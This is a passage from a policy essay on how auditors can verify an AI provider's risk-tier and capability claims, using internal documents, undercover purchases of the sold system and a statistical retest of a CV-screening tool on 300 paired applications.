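An auditor checking a provider's tier needs to see how the provider chose it. For the CV firm from the earlier sections, this means the written assessment with its dated drafts, any results from classification tools, and the engineers' description of each feature. The auditor should choose from a full list of documents, because a firm that decides which ones to hand over can leave out the draft in which an engineer called the tool a ranking system.

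An auditor needs similar records to check a developer's capability assessment. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for an earlier review of Anthropic's research-automation risks METR received five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor would also need the test logs, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model.

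Second, the auditor needs to see the system as sold. A demonstration account might leave out the column for "years of relevant experience", much as PIP's factory looked different on inspection days. EU market surveillance law already lets authorities inspect premises without notice and buy products under a false identity. An official could subscribe as a small employer, upload some applications and see what a customer sees. The auditor should repeat this check after a major update.

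Finally, the auditor must be able to rerun the provider's tests and add new ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority publish a maximum failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. Anyone with access to the system could then repeat the test and confirm or refute the provider's certificate without seeing inside the model. The paper demonstrates the approach on an automatic braking system.

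An auditor can use a similar but simpler test to check the CV firm's claim that its tool only copies details. Suppose the firm says that swapping a relevant job for an irrelevant one changes anything beyond the copied text in no more than 1 percent of applications. The auditor runs the tool on 300 pairs of applications that differ only in that job. If the true rate were above 1 percent, the chance of seeing no such change in 300 pairs would be under 5 percent (0.99^300). If the true rate were 5 percent, the auditor would expect about 15 such changes.

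The auditor has to choose the applications and keep them secret until the test, or the firm could adjust the tool to pass. Levy and Perl's method also measures random failures, not deliberate attempts to defeat a test. A perfect result would settle a fact the firm's argument depends on, but not whether the task is "narrow" in the legal sense.

Separating facts from legal judgement in this way would also make back-checks workable for AI tiers. A second team could repeat the 300 comparisons on a random share of audited products, and the authority could tie part of the first auditor's pay to how well the results matched. The auditor's opinion on the word "preparatory" would not affect that part of the pay.
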